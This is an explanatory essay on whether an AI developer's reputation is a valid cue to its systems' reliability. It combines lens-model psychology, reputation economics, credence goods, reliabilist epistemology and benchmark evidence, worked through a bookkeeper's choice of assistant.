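# Is Developer Reputation a Valid Cue to an AI System's Reliability?

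## What would make a developer's name a valid cue?

Developer reputation is what people generally believe about an organisation that trains AI models, based on its record, publicity, popularity and conduct. People often rely on it when they cannot test an AI system themselves. A bookkeeper, for example, might want an AI assistant to read supplier invoices and enter each amount in the right account. She can choose between two at the same price, one from a developer she has seen in the news for years and the other from a company she has never heard of. She has no time to try them, so the developer's name is the only difference she can see, and she has to decide how well it predicts errors in her ledger.

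Psychologists call an observable sign a cue when a person uses it to infer a quality she can't observe. The cue's validity is how closely it correlates with that quality. A developer's name could be a highly valid cue to one quality and worthless as a cue to another, so we need to specify both the quality the bookkeeper wants to infer and the cue she infers it from.

### Reputation, reliability and calibrated trust

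The developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that builds or sells a product running on that model, and the name on the bookkeeper's screen may belong to either. Reliability is how consistently a given system does a given task correctly and without harmful behaviour. Anyone who infers it from reputation is therefore using a general opinion of an organisation to judge how reliably one of its systems will do a particular job.

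Reliability also involves more than a high average score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on aviation, nuclear power and car safety to assess AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. They distinguish consistency (the same result on repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches success) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). To measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are, they run it several times on each task, take the share *p* of runs that succeed, and score the task as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds on a random half of its runs at every task scores 0. Both are right 50% of the time, but the bookkeeper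 could learn which invoices to keep for herself only if she used the consistent agent.

The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the list for systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. A reputation is usually a single overall impression, and there is no reason to expect it to correlate equally strongly with every item.

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) stress in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that more trust is not better in itself. In their experiment, 418 people in the United Kingdom rated an AI system's verdicts on pictures of skin lesions. The researchers measured calibration as the gap between those ratings and the system's actual performance on the cases each person had seen. Under this definition, a bookkeeper who avoids using a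 good assistant is also miscalibrated.

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, take two further requirements from older research on automation. Trust should change when the system's trustworthiness changes, which they call resolution, and it should differ between the system's functions, which they call specificity. Someone who trusts everything a famous developer releases equally will fall short on both, even if their overall level of trust is about right. Liao and Sundar also distinguish trust in the company or brand from trust in the model, but users do not always separate the two.

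### What a good name is made of

People can think well of a company for different reasons. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They traced trustworthiness to ability, benevolence and integrity.

Ability is skill within a specific domain. Their example is an employee whom colleagues trust with technical analysis but would not send to an important customer. A developer that has earned its reputation with models that write software has shown ability in that field, but the bookkeeper still has to ask whether handling invoices is similar enough. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the trusting person, apart from any profit motive. A developer would show it by making a fix that protects users but reduces sales. Integrity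 is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. A firm that openly and consistently pursues profit at all costs would not qualify unless that person accepts this principle. For a developer, integrity would include publishing unflattering test results and keeping promises about users' data.

Mayer and colleagues held that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. A mentor may be able and honest yet feel no attachment to a junior colleague, and a kind mentor who lacks ability can damage that colleague's career. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) similarly separate performance trust from moral trust in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, noting that an AI system can be highly capable but deceptive, or reliable but unethical.

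Popularity is separate from all three. A developer may be famous because its models are good, or because it advertises heavily, arrived early or has a controversial chief executive. The bookkeeper who has merely heard of a developer knows only that it is well known. Someone who has followed its published test results for two years knows much more, though both would say that they "know the name".

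A developer's competence bears most directly on its system's accuracy. Its honesty affects whether a user can believe the error rates it reports, and its goodwill affects what it does when its interests conflict with the user's. Mayer and colleagues expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, because third parties can report on it before the two sides have had many dealings. Reputation is third-party information, so on their account a new user should learn about a developer's honesty from its reputation sooner than about its goodwill.

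One objection to using this scheme for AI at all is that trust requires a party with motives, such as good will. On this philosophical argument, which Everett and colleagues describe, people can rely on an AI system but cannot properly trust it. The objection does not apply to trust in a developer, since a developer consists of people who have motives. But honesty is a trait of those people, and showing that their software behaves accordingly takes further evidence.

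### From a cue to a judgement

The lens model is the standard account of how people judge what they cannot see. The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed it from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes a diagram with the hidden quality, called the criterion, on one side, the person's judgement on the other, and a row of cues between them. Lines connect each cue to both sides. The strength of a cue's line to the criterion is its ecological validity, or simply its validity, and the strength of its line to the judgement is the weight the person gives it. Cues also correlate with one another. The fit between judgement and criterion is called achievement, and researchers usually express it as a correlation.

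Kenneth Hammond applied the model in a 1955 study. He had ten clinical psychologists estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, then compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, which is better than chance. The model lets a researcher ask how much of the clinicians' inaccuracy came from weak cues and how much from poor use of them.

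An equation separates these sources of error. In the form that Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026), in *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, give for the case where the leftover errors on the two sides are unrelated, it reads:

*achievement = G × Rₑ × Rᵢ*

Here *Rₑ* is how well the cues predict the criterion, *Rᵢ* is how consistently the person applies her own rule, and *G* is how well her rule matches the best one. If she knows only the developer's name, *G* is 1 as long as she is right about whether it indicates higher or lower reliability. If the name then correlates at 0.6 with reliability and her consistency is 0.8, her judgements will correlate with the truth at 0.48. Perfect consistency would raise that to 0.6, the most she can achieve from the name alone, however carefully she thinks about it.

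In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) adapted the lens model to AI systems, calling their version the Trustworthiness Assessment Model. It starts from actual trustworthiness, which is how well a system meets a particular person's standards for a particular task at a particular time. The same system can therefore be more trustworthy for one user than for another. An accuracy of 85% may be enough for a novice who would do worse alone, but not for an expert who would do better. If a system detects skin cancer with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets a 90% standard for a patient with light skin but not for one with dark skin.

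Nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly, so people work from cues, and four conditions decide how well that goes:

- **Relevance** is how strongly the cue correlates with actual trustworthiness.
- **Availability** is whether the person can get at the cue at all. The quality of the training data might be highly relevant, but users rarely have access to it.
- **Detection** is whether she notices it. Information behind a faint hyperlink is available and may still escape her.
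- **Utilisation** is whether she interprets the cue correctly and weighs it appropriately.

The outcome is perceived trustworthiness, and the assessment is accurate when it matches the actual kind.

A developer's name is usually available and easy to detect because it is printed on the product, except where a deployer sells the model under its own brand. The likelier obstacles are relevance and utilisation, and Schlicker and colleagues raise doubts about both. They give a brand's popularity as an example of a cue that may be less relevant, and the belief that a popular company's logo indicates high accuracy as an example of inadequate use. Their paper is conceptual. It supports both examples with citations but does not measure the correlation between any developer's popularity and the quality of its systems. Both examples also concern popularity, and a record of competence or honesty might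 be a better cue.

In the same model, Schlicker and colleagues call a cue primary when it comes from the system itself, such as an output, and secondary when it comes from somebody else's assessment, such as a certificate or a colleague's recommendation. Reputation in the wider sense consists largely of secondary cues. It saves effort, since others have already done some of the assessing. But they had their own standards, and people who admired an assistant's lively conversation were not assessing its work on ledgers. Secondary cues can also be wrong through ignorance or deliberate deception. Schlicker and colleagues give the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of deception.

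Schlicker and colleagues call an assessment justified when a person has properly used the cues she had, and accurate when it matches the facts. The bookkeeper could reason faultlessly from a good name and still end up with an assistant that misreads invoices, because she had no access to the cue that would have warned her. Partly for this reason, they are wary of the term "calibrated trust", which researchers have used for accurate perception, for trust that matches a system's accuracy, and for correct decisions to accept or reject its outputs. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares how students and employees see their university's chatbot and ChatGPT, treats the fit between actual and perceived trustworthiness as one facet of calibration. A developer's name can help or harm accurate perception more directly than the other facets, because the user forms her perception before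 she has seen any output.

### Two measures of validity

The usual measure of a cue's validity is its correlation with the quality it is meant to indicate. Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The table gives invented figures for five developers, each with one assistant.

| Developer | Reputation score (0–10) | Has the bookkeeper heard of it? | Average accuracy over ten office tasks | Accuracy at reading invoices |
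|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Yes | 88% | 81% |
| B | 7 | Yes | 90% | 84% |
| C | 5 | Yes | 82% | 83% |
| D | 3 | No | 84% | 86% |
| E | 1 | No | 76% | 80% |

The reputation scores lie 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 points from their mean, and the average accuracies lie 4, 6, −2, 0 and −8 points from theirs. The products of the paired deviations add up to 60. The squared deviations add up to 40 for reputation and 120 for accuracy, so the correlation is 60 divided by the square root of 40 × 120, or 0.87. That is a strong cue, but five developers are very few. If reputation and accuracy were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still occur by chance in about one in seventeen such samples. Any study of a market with only a handful of leading developers has the same problem.

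The other measure suits a person who has heard of some options and not of others. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, studied the recognition heuristic, by which a person who recognises only one of two things infers that it ranks higher. It can work surprisingly well. They asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All the Germans did, and about half of them had never heard of San Antonio.

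To measure how far recognition justifies such confidence, they take every pair in which a person recognises exactly one option. If *R* is the number of pairs in which the recognised option is better and *W* the number in which it is worse, the recognition validity is *R*/(*R* + *W*). An uninformative cue has a validity of 0.5. The bookkeeper has heard of A, B and C but not of D or E, which makes six pairs. The recognised developer has the higher average accuracy in every pair except C against D, so the recognition validity is 5/6, or 0.83.

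Goldstein and Gigerenzer also explain how recognising a name could indicate a quality that people can't observe directly. Something people encounter has to reflect that quality. For example, few outsiders know the size of a university's endowment, but newspapers may mention rich universities more often, and people come to recognise the names they read. The cue fails if the mentions don't reflect the quality or if people don't remember the names. If newspapers wrote about AI developers mainly because of their lawsuits or fund-raising, readers would recognise the names but learn little from that about accuracy. If recognition correlated negatively with accuracy, the unrecognised developer would probably be the better choice.

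Both measures depend on which developers are compared. Among A, B and C alone, the correlation falls from 0.87 to 0.72, and between the two most respected, A and B, the more respected developer has the less accurate assistant. Recognition doesn't help there because the bookkeeper knows both names. Narrowing the range of developers tends to weaken a cue because there is less difference to predict. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that the frontier providers clustered together on overall reliability. A name might therefore help distinguish established developers from obscure ones but be of little use in choosing among the established ones.

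The last column of the table shows a worse problem for the bookkeeper. Reputation has zero correlation with accuracy at reading invoices. The recognised developer wins three of the six pairs and loses three, for a recognition validity of 0.5. If she has to choose between A and D and picks the famous name, she gets the assistant that reads 81% of invoices correctly instead of the one that reads 86% correctly. The high validity over ten tasks would help someone who wanted one assistant for all of them, but it does not carry over to each task separately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes a statistical check for this, an analysis of variance components, which can show that an apparent difference between agents is really an interaction between agent and task, so which agent is ahead depends on the task.

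### Validity and weight

How well a developer's name predicts reliability is a separate question from how much it affects users' trust. A researcher could answer the first question by comparing developers' reputations with their systems' test results, which requires no data from users. To measure the effect on trust, she could show people identical outputs under different names and record how much their trust changes, without needing to know whether the outputs were good.

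People can give a cue more or less weight than its validity warrants. Schlicker and colleagues mention human-like design, which often raises trust although any developer can add it to a system of any quality. The quality of training data is a potentially relevant cue, but it gets little weight because few users see it. There is some reason to hope that weight follows validity, since Goldstein, looking back on later research, reported that people rely on recognition more where its validity is higher. But Scholten and colleagues cite evidence that people new to a field begin with the cues that stand out, whatever their validity, and few things about an AI product stand out more than its developer's name.

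Preferring famous developers is therefore not a mistake in itself, but a valid cue can still be misused. Suppose assistants from well-known developers are two percentage points more accurate at reading invoices, but the bookkeeper expects them to be twenty points more accurate. She will rank the assistants correctly, and her achievement in the lens model will look excellent because it is only a correlation. But she overestimates the difference, so she will stop checking entries that she ought to check.

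## Why would a good name carry information about quality?

The bookkeeper's preference for a developer she has heard of makes sense only if something links names to quality. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to show what can happen in a market without such a link. Sellers know which of their cars are defective, or "lemons" in American slang, and buyers don't.

The same reasoning applies to bookkeeping assistants. Suppose half of them are good, worth $100 a month to a customer and costing $80 to provide, and half are poor, worth $40 and costing $20. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay no more than the average value, $70. Providers of good assistants lose money at that price and leave. Customers then realise that only poor assistants remain, and the price falls to $40. No good assistants are sold, even though a customer and a good provider would both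 gain from a sale at any price between $80 and $100.

Good providers suffer because customers judge each of them by the market average. A provider that improves its assistant raises that average slightly, so most of the reward goes to its competitors. Akerlof counted brand names among the remedies. A name lets customers tell one seller's products from another's and avoid a seller that has disappointed them.

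### A name as something to lose

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. They left out courts and assumed that managers don't value honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that customers share information freely, so a firm that cheats one of them loses all future sales that depend on trust.

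The threat of losing customers doesn't deter a firm from cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. The firm then has no future profit to lose, so it does better by selling poor quality at the high-quality price once. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they can't verify. Firms therefore keep supplying good quality only if the price stays far enough above cost that the profits they would lose by cheating exceed the one-time gain. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who noted that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers trusted them with precious metals.

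Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper whose published version followed in 1983, derived the necessary premium. He allowed for a chance that customers never observe the true quality, and gave safety features as an example. Let *d* be the chance that they do observe it, π the yearly profit a firm owes to its good name, *r* the yearly discount rate and *g* the gain from cutting quality. A profit of π every year is worth π/*r* today, and Shapiro's result rearranges to a simple condition. The firm keeps quality up if

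*d × π/r ≥ g*

Suppose a developer's name earns it $10 million a year and the discount rate is 10%, so the name is worth $100 million. If the developer could save $30 million by testing its next model less thoroughly, it would not do so if the chance of being caught was at least 30%. The threshold is the same if it could save $30 million every year until customers noticed. If the name earned $2 million a year, it would be worth $20 million, and the developer would cut testing even if it was certain to be caught.

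Delayed detection also weakens the threat. If customers are sure to notice a cut in quality but take *n* years, then in Shapiro's model π must be at least *g* × ((1 + *r*)ⁿ − 1). With a delay of four years, the developer would need to earn about $13.9 million a year from its name to stay honest, but it earns $10 million. A minimum quality standard helps by limiting how far a firm can cut quality. This reduces *g*, so a lower chance of detection is enough to keep the firm honest.

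When the condition holds for every firm in Shapiro's model, firms with good, middling and poor reputations coexist, and each delivers the quality its customers expect. Reputation would then be a perfectly valid cue in the lens model's terms. This result depends partly on the assumption that a firm's reputation in each period equals its quality in the previous one. Real reputations adjust more slowly, and Shapiro (1982) argued in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that they work imperfectly because firms are rewarded for quality only after a lag.

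These models also give some reason to take popularity seriously. In Rogerson's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1983), customers judge quality imperfectly even after use, but better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings new ones. Klein and Leffler argued that even advertising can be a good sign. A firm can't recover what it spent promoting its name if customers desert it, so heavy spending suggests that it plans to keep them. That argument is weaker for a young industry full of first-time users because, as Klein and Leffler acknowledge, an inflow of uninformed customers raises the short-run gain from cheating.

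### One name on many products

Developers usually sell several products under the same name, which economists call umbrella branding. In *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality*, Wernerfelt (1988) modelled the established name as a bond, something valuable that the firm forfeits if it breaks its promise. Customers who find the new product bad may conclude that the old one is bad too.

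Suppose the developer from the example launches a payroll tool that would earn $2 million a year from a good name, and could save $30 million by making it badly. Under a separate name, the developer would have too little to lose by skimping. Under the shared name, it would risk $12 million a year, worth $120 million. A detection chance of 0.25 is then enough to deter it from skimping on the payroll tool alone, and 0.5 is enough to deter it from skimping on both products at once. The shared name makes the new tool's quality credible because the old product earns more than is needed to deter skimping on that product alone. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, found that only a firm with a monopoly on at least one product can use its reputation in this way.

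Economists disagree about how often a shared brand name signals quality. Hakenes and Peitz, in *Umbrella Branding and the Provision of Quality*, found that a firm may still choose low quality under a shared name. Sridhar Moorthy argued in 2012 that a shared name can hardly signal quality if it is cheaper than launching a new one. In reply, Wernerfelt (2012), in *On Brand Extension as a Signal of Product Quality*, admitted that he had never liked his earlier assumption that sharing a name costs more. He defended the signal by pointing to indirect costs, such as the risk to the old product, and to marketing managers who described their intentions in these terms. An AI developer spends almost nothing at launch to put its name on another product. The name is therefore evidence of the product's quality only to the extent that a failure would hurt sales of the developer's other products.

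A shared name can be informative without any such calculation. Shapiro noted that some producers find quality easier to achieve, such as a repair shop with expensive machinery or a well-trained worker, but he left this out of his model to isolate the effect of reputation. An AI developer's models share research staff, data, training methods and testing tools. If those are good, they should benefit several models, including in ways that customers would never notice. They can also spread a flaw from one model to others. They support an inference only about products that use them, which excludes a tool that the developer bought from another company and renamed.

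### What a track record can justify

The bookkeeper can follow all of this without knowing how a model works, and nobody could check every step of its computation anyway. Philosophers have asked whether people can be justified in believing the output of such a system. In *Grounds for trust* (2019), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that they can be, at least for computer simulations. Their view, computational reliabilism, builds on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A reliable machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck.

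Durán and Formanek add that users should be able to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They name four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check a program against its mathematical model and its results against the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic.

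A developer's reputation could roughly summarize its past successes and failures, but only if the people who formed that reputation had a reliable way of learning about them.

*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the view to machine learning and treats acceptance by scientific communities and the public as one kind of indicator of reliability, alongside technical performance and sound scientific practice. No single indicator guarantees it. The paper also distinguishes reliability from a track record, because a reliable algorithm would give true results across the relevant range of cases, including those that have not come up yet. Later evidence can therefore overturn the reasons a track record provides, which *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) calls defeasible.

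A method's good record can fail to carry over when the task changes. Durán and Formanek warn against taking a method that succeeded in one domain into a completely different one. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) describes the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software modules that had worked properly on Ariane 4, a rocket with different flight dynamics. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number that one part of the program could store.

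Durán's paper is mainly a reply to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who objects that a few very serious errors can destroy an algorithm's claim to reliability even if they hardly change its success rate. For example, a face-recognition program that almost always identifies the right suspect might wrongly place one innocent person at a crime scene. Durán answers that such errors occur when an indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing, and he looks for conditions under which users can keep their justification despite the risk. Whether or not Durán's answer succeeds, the objection matters for someone relying on a developer's name, because reputations form around typical performance and may not reflect the risk of a rare disaster until one happens.

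P. D. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* (2025) raises a more basic doubt. Even if ChatGPT is reliable to some known degree, Magnus points out, nothing follows about Google's Gemini, and each chatbot changes as engineers keep adjusting it. Robertson, in *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), is more favourable to the view that sound inductive evidence can justify trust in a system nobody can explain. Magnus's point holds between developers, but shared staff and methods provide some link between one developer's models. The track record could therefore belong to the developer's way of making models, though it would be short, with one entry for each model instead of one for each answer.

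Users also differ in how they interpret a system's output. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliability belongs to the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including how she reads the output. When a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may take it as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. Schmidt and Blatt also want a higher threshold where the moral stakes are higher, and they conclude that most users have to rely on certification. A developer's general reputation is a poor substitute for certification because it is not specific to a user, a task or a level of risk.

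### How an outsider can read the record

The bookkeeper also has to find out what the record is. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) studies the similar problem of a layperson choosing between two experts who disagree. He distinguishes a real expert, who has many true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it, from a "reputational expert", who is widely believed to be an expert. A layperson can consider the experts' arguments, whether others agree with them, their credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests, and their track records.

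Agreement among reviewers is easy to overrate because some may only be repeating others. Suppose a reviewer praises 80% of good assistants and 40% of bad ones. If the bookkeeper thinks an assistant equally likely to be good or bad, one favourable review should raise her confidence that it is good from 50% to 67%. A second favourable review from someone who tested it independently should raise it to 80%. But if the second reviewer just repeats the first, her confidence should stay at 67%, however many others do the same. Goldman's general rule is that another person's agreement counts as evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Much of a famous developer's reputation may consist of people repeating a few original judgements.

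A source's interests also affect how much its claims can be trusted. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A developer's account of its own model deserves similar caution.

Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. In 2000, few people could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has shown expertise to people who know no astronomy. Both this use of track records and the condition *d* × π/*r* ≥ *g* require the answer to become known eventually.

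### Errors that never come to light

For some products, a good name never carries information about quality. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term "credence goods" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* for products whose quality customers can't judge even after using them. Dulleck and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that this extended an earlier classification that included search goods, such as clothes, which people can inspect before buying, and experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge afterwards. Car repair is the usual example of a credence good, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed all the new parts.

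An AI assistant can be both an experience good and a credence good. If it enters $540 for an invoice of $450, the bookkeeper will probably find the mistake when she compares her ledger with the bank statement. If it records a new machine as a repair, the totals still match, and she may never find out unless an auditor does. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.6 for a wrong amount and 0.05 for a wrong category. If the developer's good name is worth $100 million, its expected loss is $60 million from neglecting amounts and $5 million from neglecting categories. If neglecting either one would save $30 million, the developer would take care only over amounts. It could then deserve its good name for avoiding the errors customers see, but the bookkeeper could infer little from that name about the errors they rarely detect.

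Even visible errors may not reveal a decline in quality, because every model makes some. If an assistant used to misread 2% of invoices and a cheaper version misreads 4%, a bookkeeper with 50 invoices a month should expect one error a month from the old version and two from the new. But the old version would also have made two or more errors in about a quarter of months, so she has little reason to suspect a change. Someone who pooled the records of a thousand bookkeepers would see it at once. The chance of detection therefore depends heavily on researchers, auditors and journalists who test models and publish what they find. It also depends on customers knowing which developer to blame, which they may not if a deployer offers the model under its own brand without naming the developer.

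### Scores and standing

Public test results could provide that pooled evidence, but developers have some influence over which results the public sees. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes Chatbot Arena, which has been one of the most popular rankings. Users put a question to two anonymous models and choose the more helpful answer, and the votes determine each model's score. Hiding the names keeps reputation from influencing the votes, but the paper warns that developers can fit their models too closely to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

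*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a small group of providers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the main beneficiaries. Selective publication inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good, since each score contains some luck and the provider picks the luckiest. The best of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the highest score by around 100 points. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 100-point lead would win about 64% of its contests.

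The organisers disputed the study, replying that one provider's choice to submit more models for testing does not make the process unfair to others. They have a point to the extent that the versions really differ, because trying several and releasing the best is ordinary product development and gives users a better model. But the researchers also submitted their own models to the live site and found that a provider could gain an advantage by submitting identical or nearly identical versions. Since that part of the gain is luck and went to companies that were already famous, it would make fame look like a better cue to quality than it is.

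A developer's reputation can also change for reasons unrelated to how well its models work. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek's use of Italians' personal data, and days later the Australian government banned DeepSeek's products from its devices on security grounds. Neither decision was about the accuracy of the models' answers. The bookkeeper may have good reason to avoid a developer because she cares where her suppliers' invoices end up, but she would be wrong to conclude that its model misreads more invoices.

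Such events can also weaken the incentive to maintain quality. Suppose the developer with the $10 million name has a 10% chance each year of losing it in a political dispute, however good its products are. The future profits it can protect by behaving well are then worth $45 million instead of $100 million, and the chance of detection needed to keep it honest rises from 0.3 to about 0.67.

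## Does the name predict accuracy across different tasks?

A developer can deserve its good reputation and still have a model that reads invoices badly. Reputations tend to form around work that many people see, such as conversation, programming and mathematics, and few people publish test results for bookkeeping. The developer's name therefore helps a bookkeeper only if models that do well at the more visible tasks also tend to do well at bookkeeping.

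### The jagged frontier

A developer's name may not predict accuracy across different tasks. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes how AI improves people's work on some tasks and worsens it on others that seem about as hard, even within one job. The paper calls this uneven boundary a jagged frontier.

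Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) summarises the design of an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work with no AI, with GPT-4 (then OpenAI's leading model), or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts. Some consultants had to complete 18 tasks involved in devising a product and planning its launch. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. Others had to solve a business case by combining a spreadsheet with interviews. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The correct answer was reached by 84.5% of the consultants without AI, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

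The developer and the model were the same in both tasks, so neither could have told a consultant which task was riskier. But the experiment measured people working with a model, and some of the loss may have come from consultants accepting a plausible wrong answer that they would have avoided alone. The researchers also chose the second task because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result shows that such gaps exist but does not measure how common they are.

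Models have improved a lot since then. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects, such as architecture, video and data analysis, and measures how often human judges find the result at least as good as a paid professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. By November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment, has called that model "jagged AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means a system that can do most of what people can.) Mollick, who had given it tasks such as starting a profitable business and doing original academic research, thinks AI can now do far more than before but is still uneven across tasks.

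### Evidence for a general factor

However, a large body of test results shows that good models are good at nearly everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) treats benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, like the parts of an intelligence test and models like the people taking it. The psychologist Charles Spearman had noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he explained this by a general factor, *g*. Krakauer compared results on eight benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and found a positive correlation between scores in all 28 pairs of benchmarks.

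Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Because the agreement is so broad, Epoch AI combines benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

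Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the same kind of data. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum accounted for about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to tests of science, programming, mathematics and common sense. If one factor of that size affected all the tests equally, any two of them would correlate at about 0.5.

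The reason scores rise together matters to the bookkeeper, and the same analysis offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer can only raise or lower that ability. A model that excels at mathematics should therefore be good at invoices too. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want many abilities and developers pay to improve them all. A model would be good at invoices only if its developer had worked on something similar. Benchmark results look much the same in both worlds, since benchmarks mostly test things that developers care about. Heavy spending on specialised training data suggests a contingent world, although such data might also improve performance on other tasks.

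Studies also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023: one found a single general factor, and the other found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). It attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in which models researchers test and to sets of benchmarks that don't cover the full range of tasks.

### Old models inflate the correlation

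Epoch AI's correlation of 0.73 is probably too high for somebody choosing a product today. Some benchmarks include models from 2019 alongside models from late 2025, and the newer ones score higher on almost everything. As Epoch AI acknowledges, this pushes correlations up. The bookkeeper is choosing among current products, which differ much less in general ability.

A standard formula shows how much this could matter. Let *r* be the correlation in the full group, and let *u* be the spread of general ability among the models she is considering, as a fraction of the spread in the full group. If the relation between ability and performance is otherwise the same, the correlation in her smaller group is

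*r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)*

With *r* = 0.73, halving the spread lowers the correlation to about 0.47, and quartering it lowers the correlation to about 0.26. These figures are rough because they treat Epoch AI's rank correlation as an ordinary one. A correlation of 0.5 between public tests and a particular office task is therefore a reasonable working assumption, though nobody seems to have measured it for invoices.

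### From public tests to one task

Suppose a developer's model scores 1.5 standard deviations above average on public tests. (About two thirds of models score within one standard deviation of the average.) If scores on those tests correlate at *r* with scores on a given task, the best estimate is that the model will score *r* × 1.5 standard deviations above average on that task. Its actual score will vary around that estimate with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

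With *r* = 0.5, the bookkeeper should expect the model to be 0.75 standard deviations above average at reading invoices, with a remaining spread of about 0.87 standard deviations. If assistants on the market average 82% accuracy with a standard deviation of 4 points, her estimate is 85% and the remaining spread is about 3.5 points, so anything from 78% to 92% would be unsurprising. Before she looked at the tests, that range was 74% to 90%, so the results raised her estimate by 3 points but narrowed the range by only 2.

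The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. Its last column compares the model with a rival that scores 1 standard deviation above average on the public tests.

| Correlation between public tests and the task | Expected position on the task | Remaining spread | Chance of being above average on the task | Chance of beating the rival on the task |
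|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +0.38 | 0.97 | 65% | 54% |
| 0.5 | +0.75 | 0.87 | 81% | 58% |
| 0.73 | +1.10 | 0.68 | 95% | 65% |

A strong public record is thus good evidence that a model will be better than average at an untested task, but weak evidence for preferring one strong model to another. At a correlation of 0.5, picking the better-scoring of the two is right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

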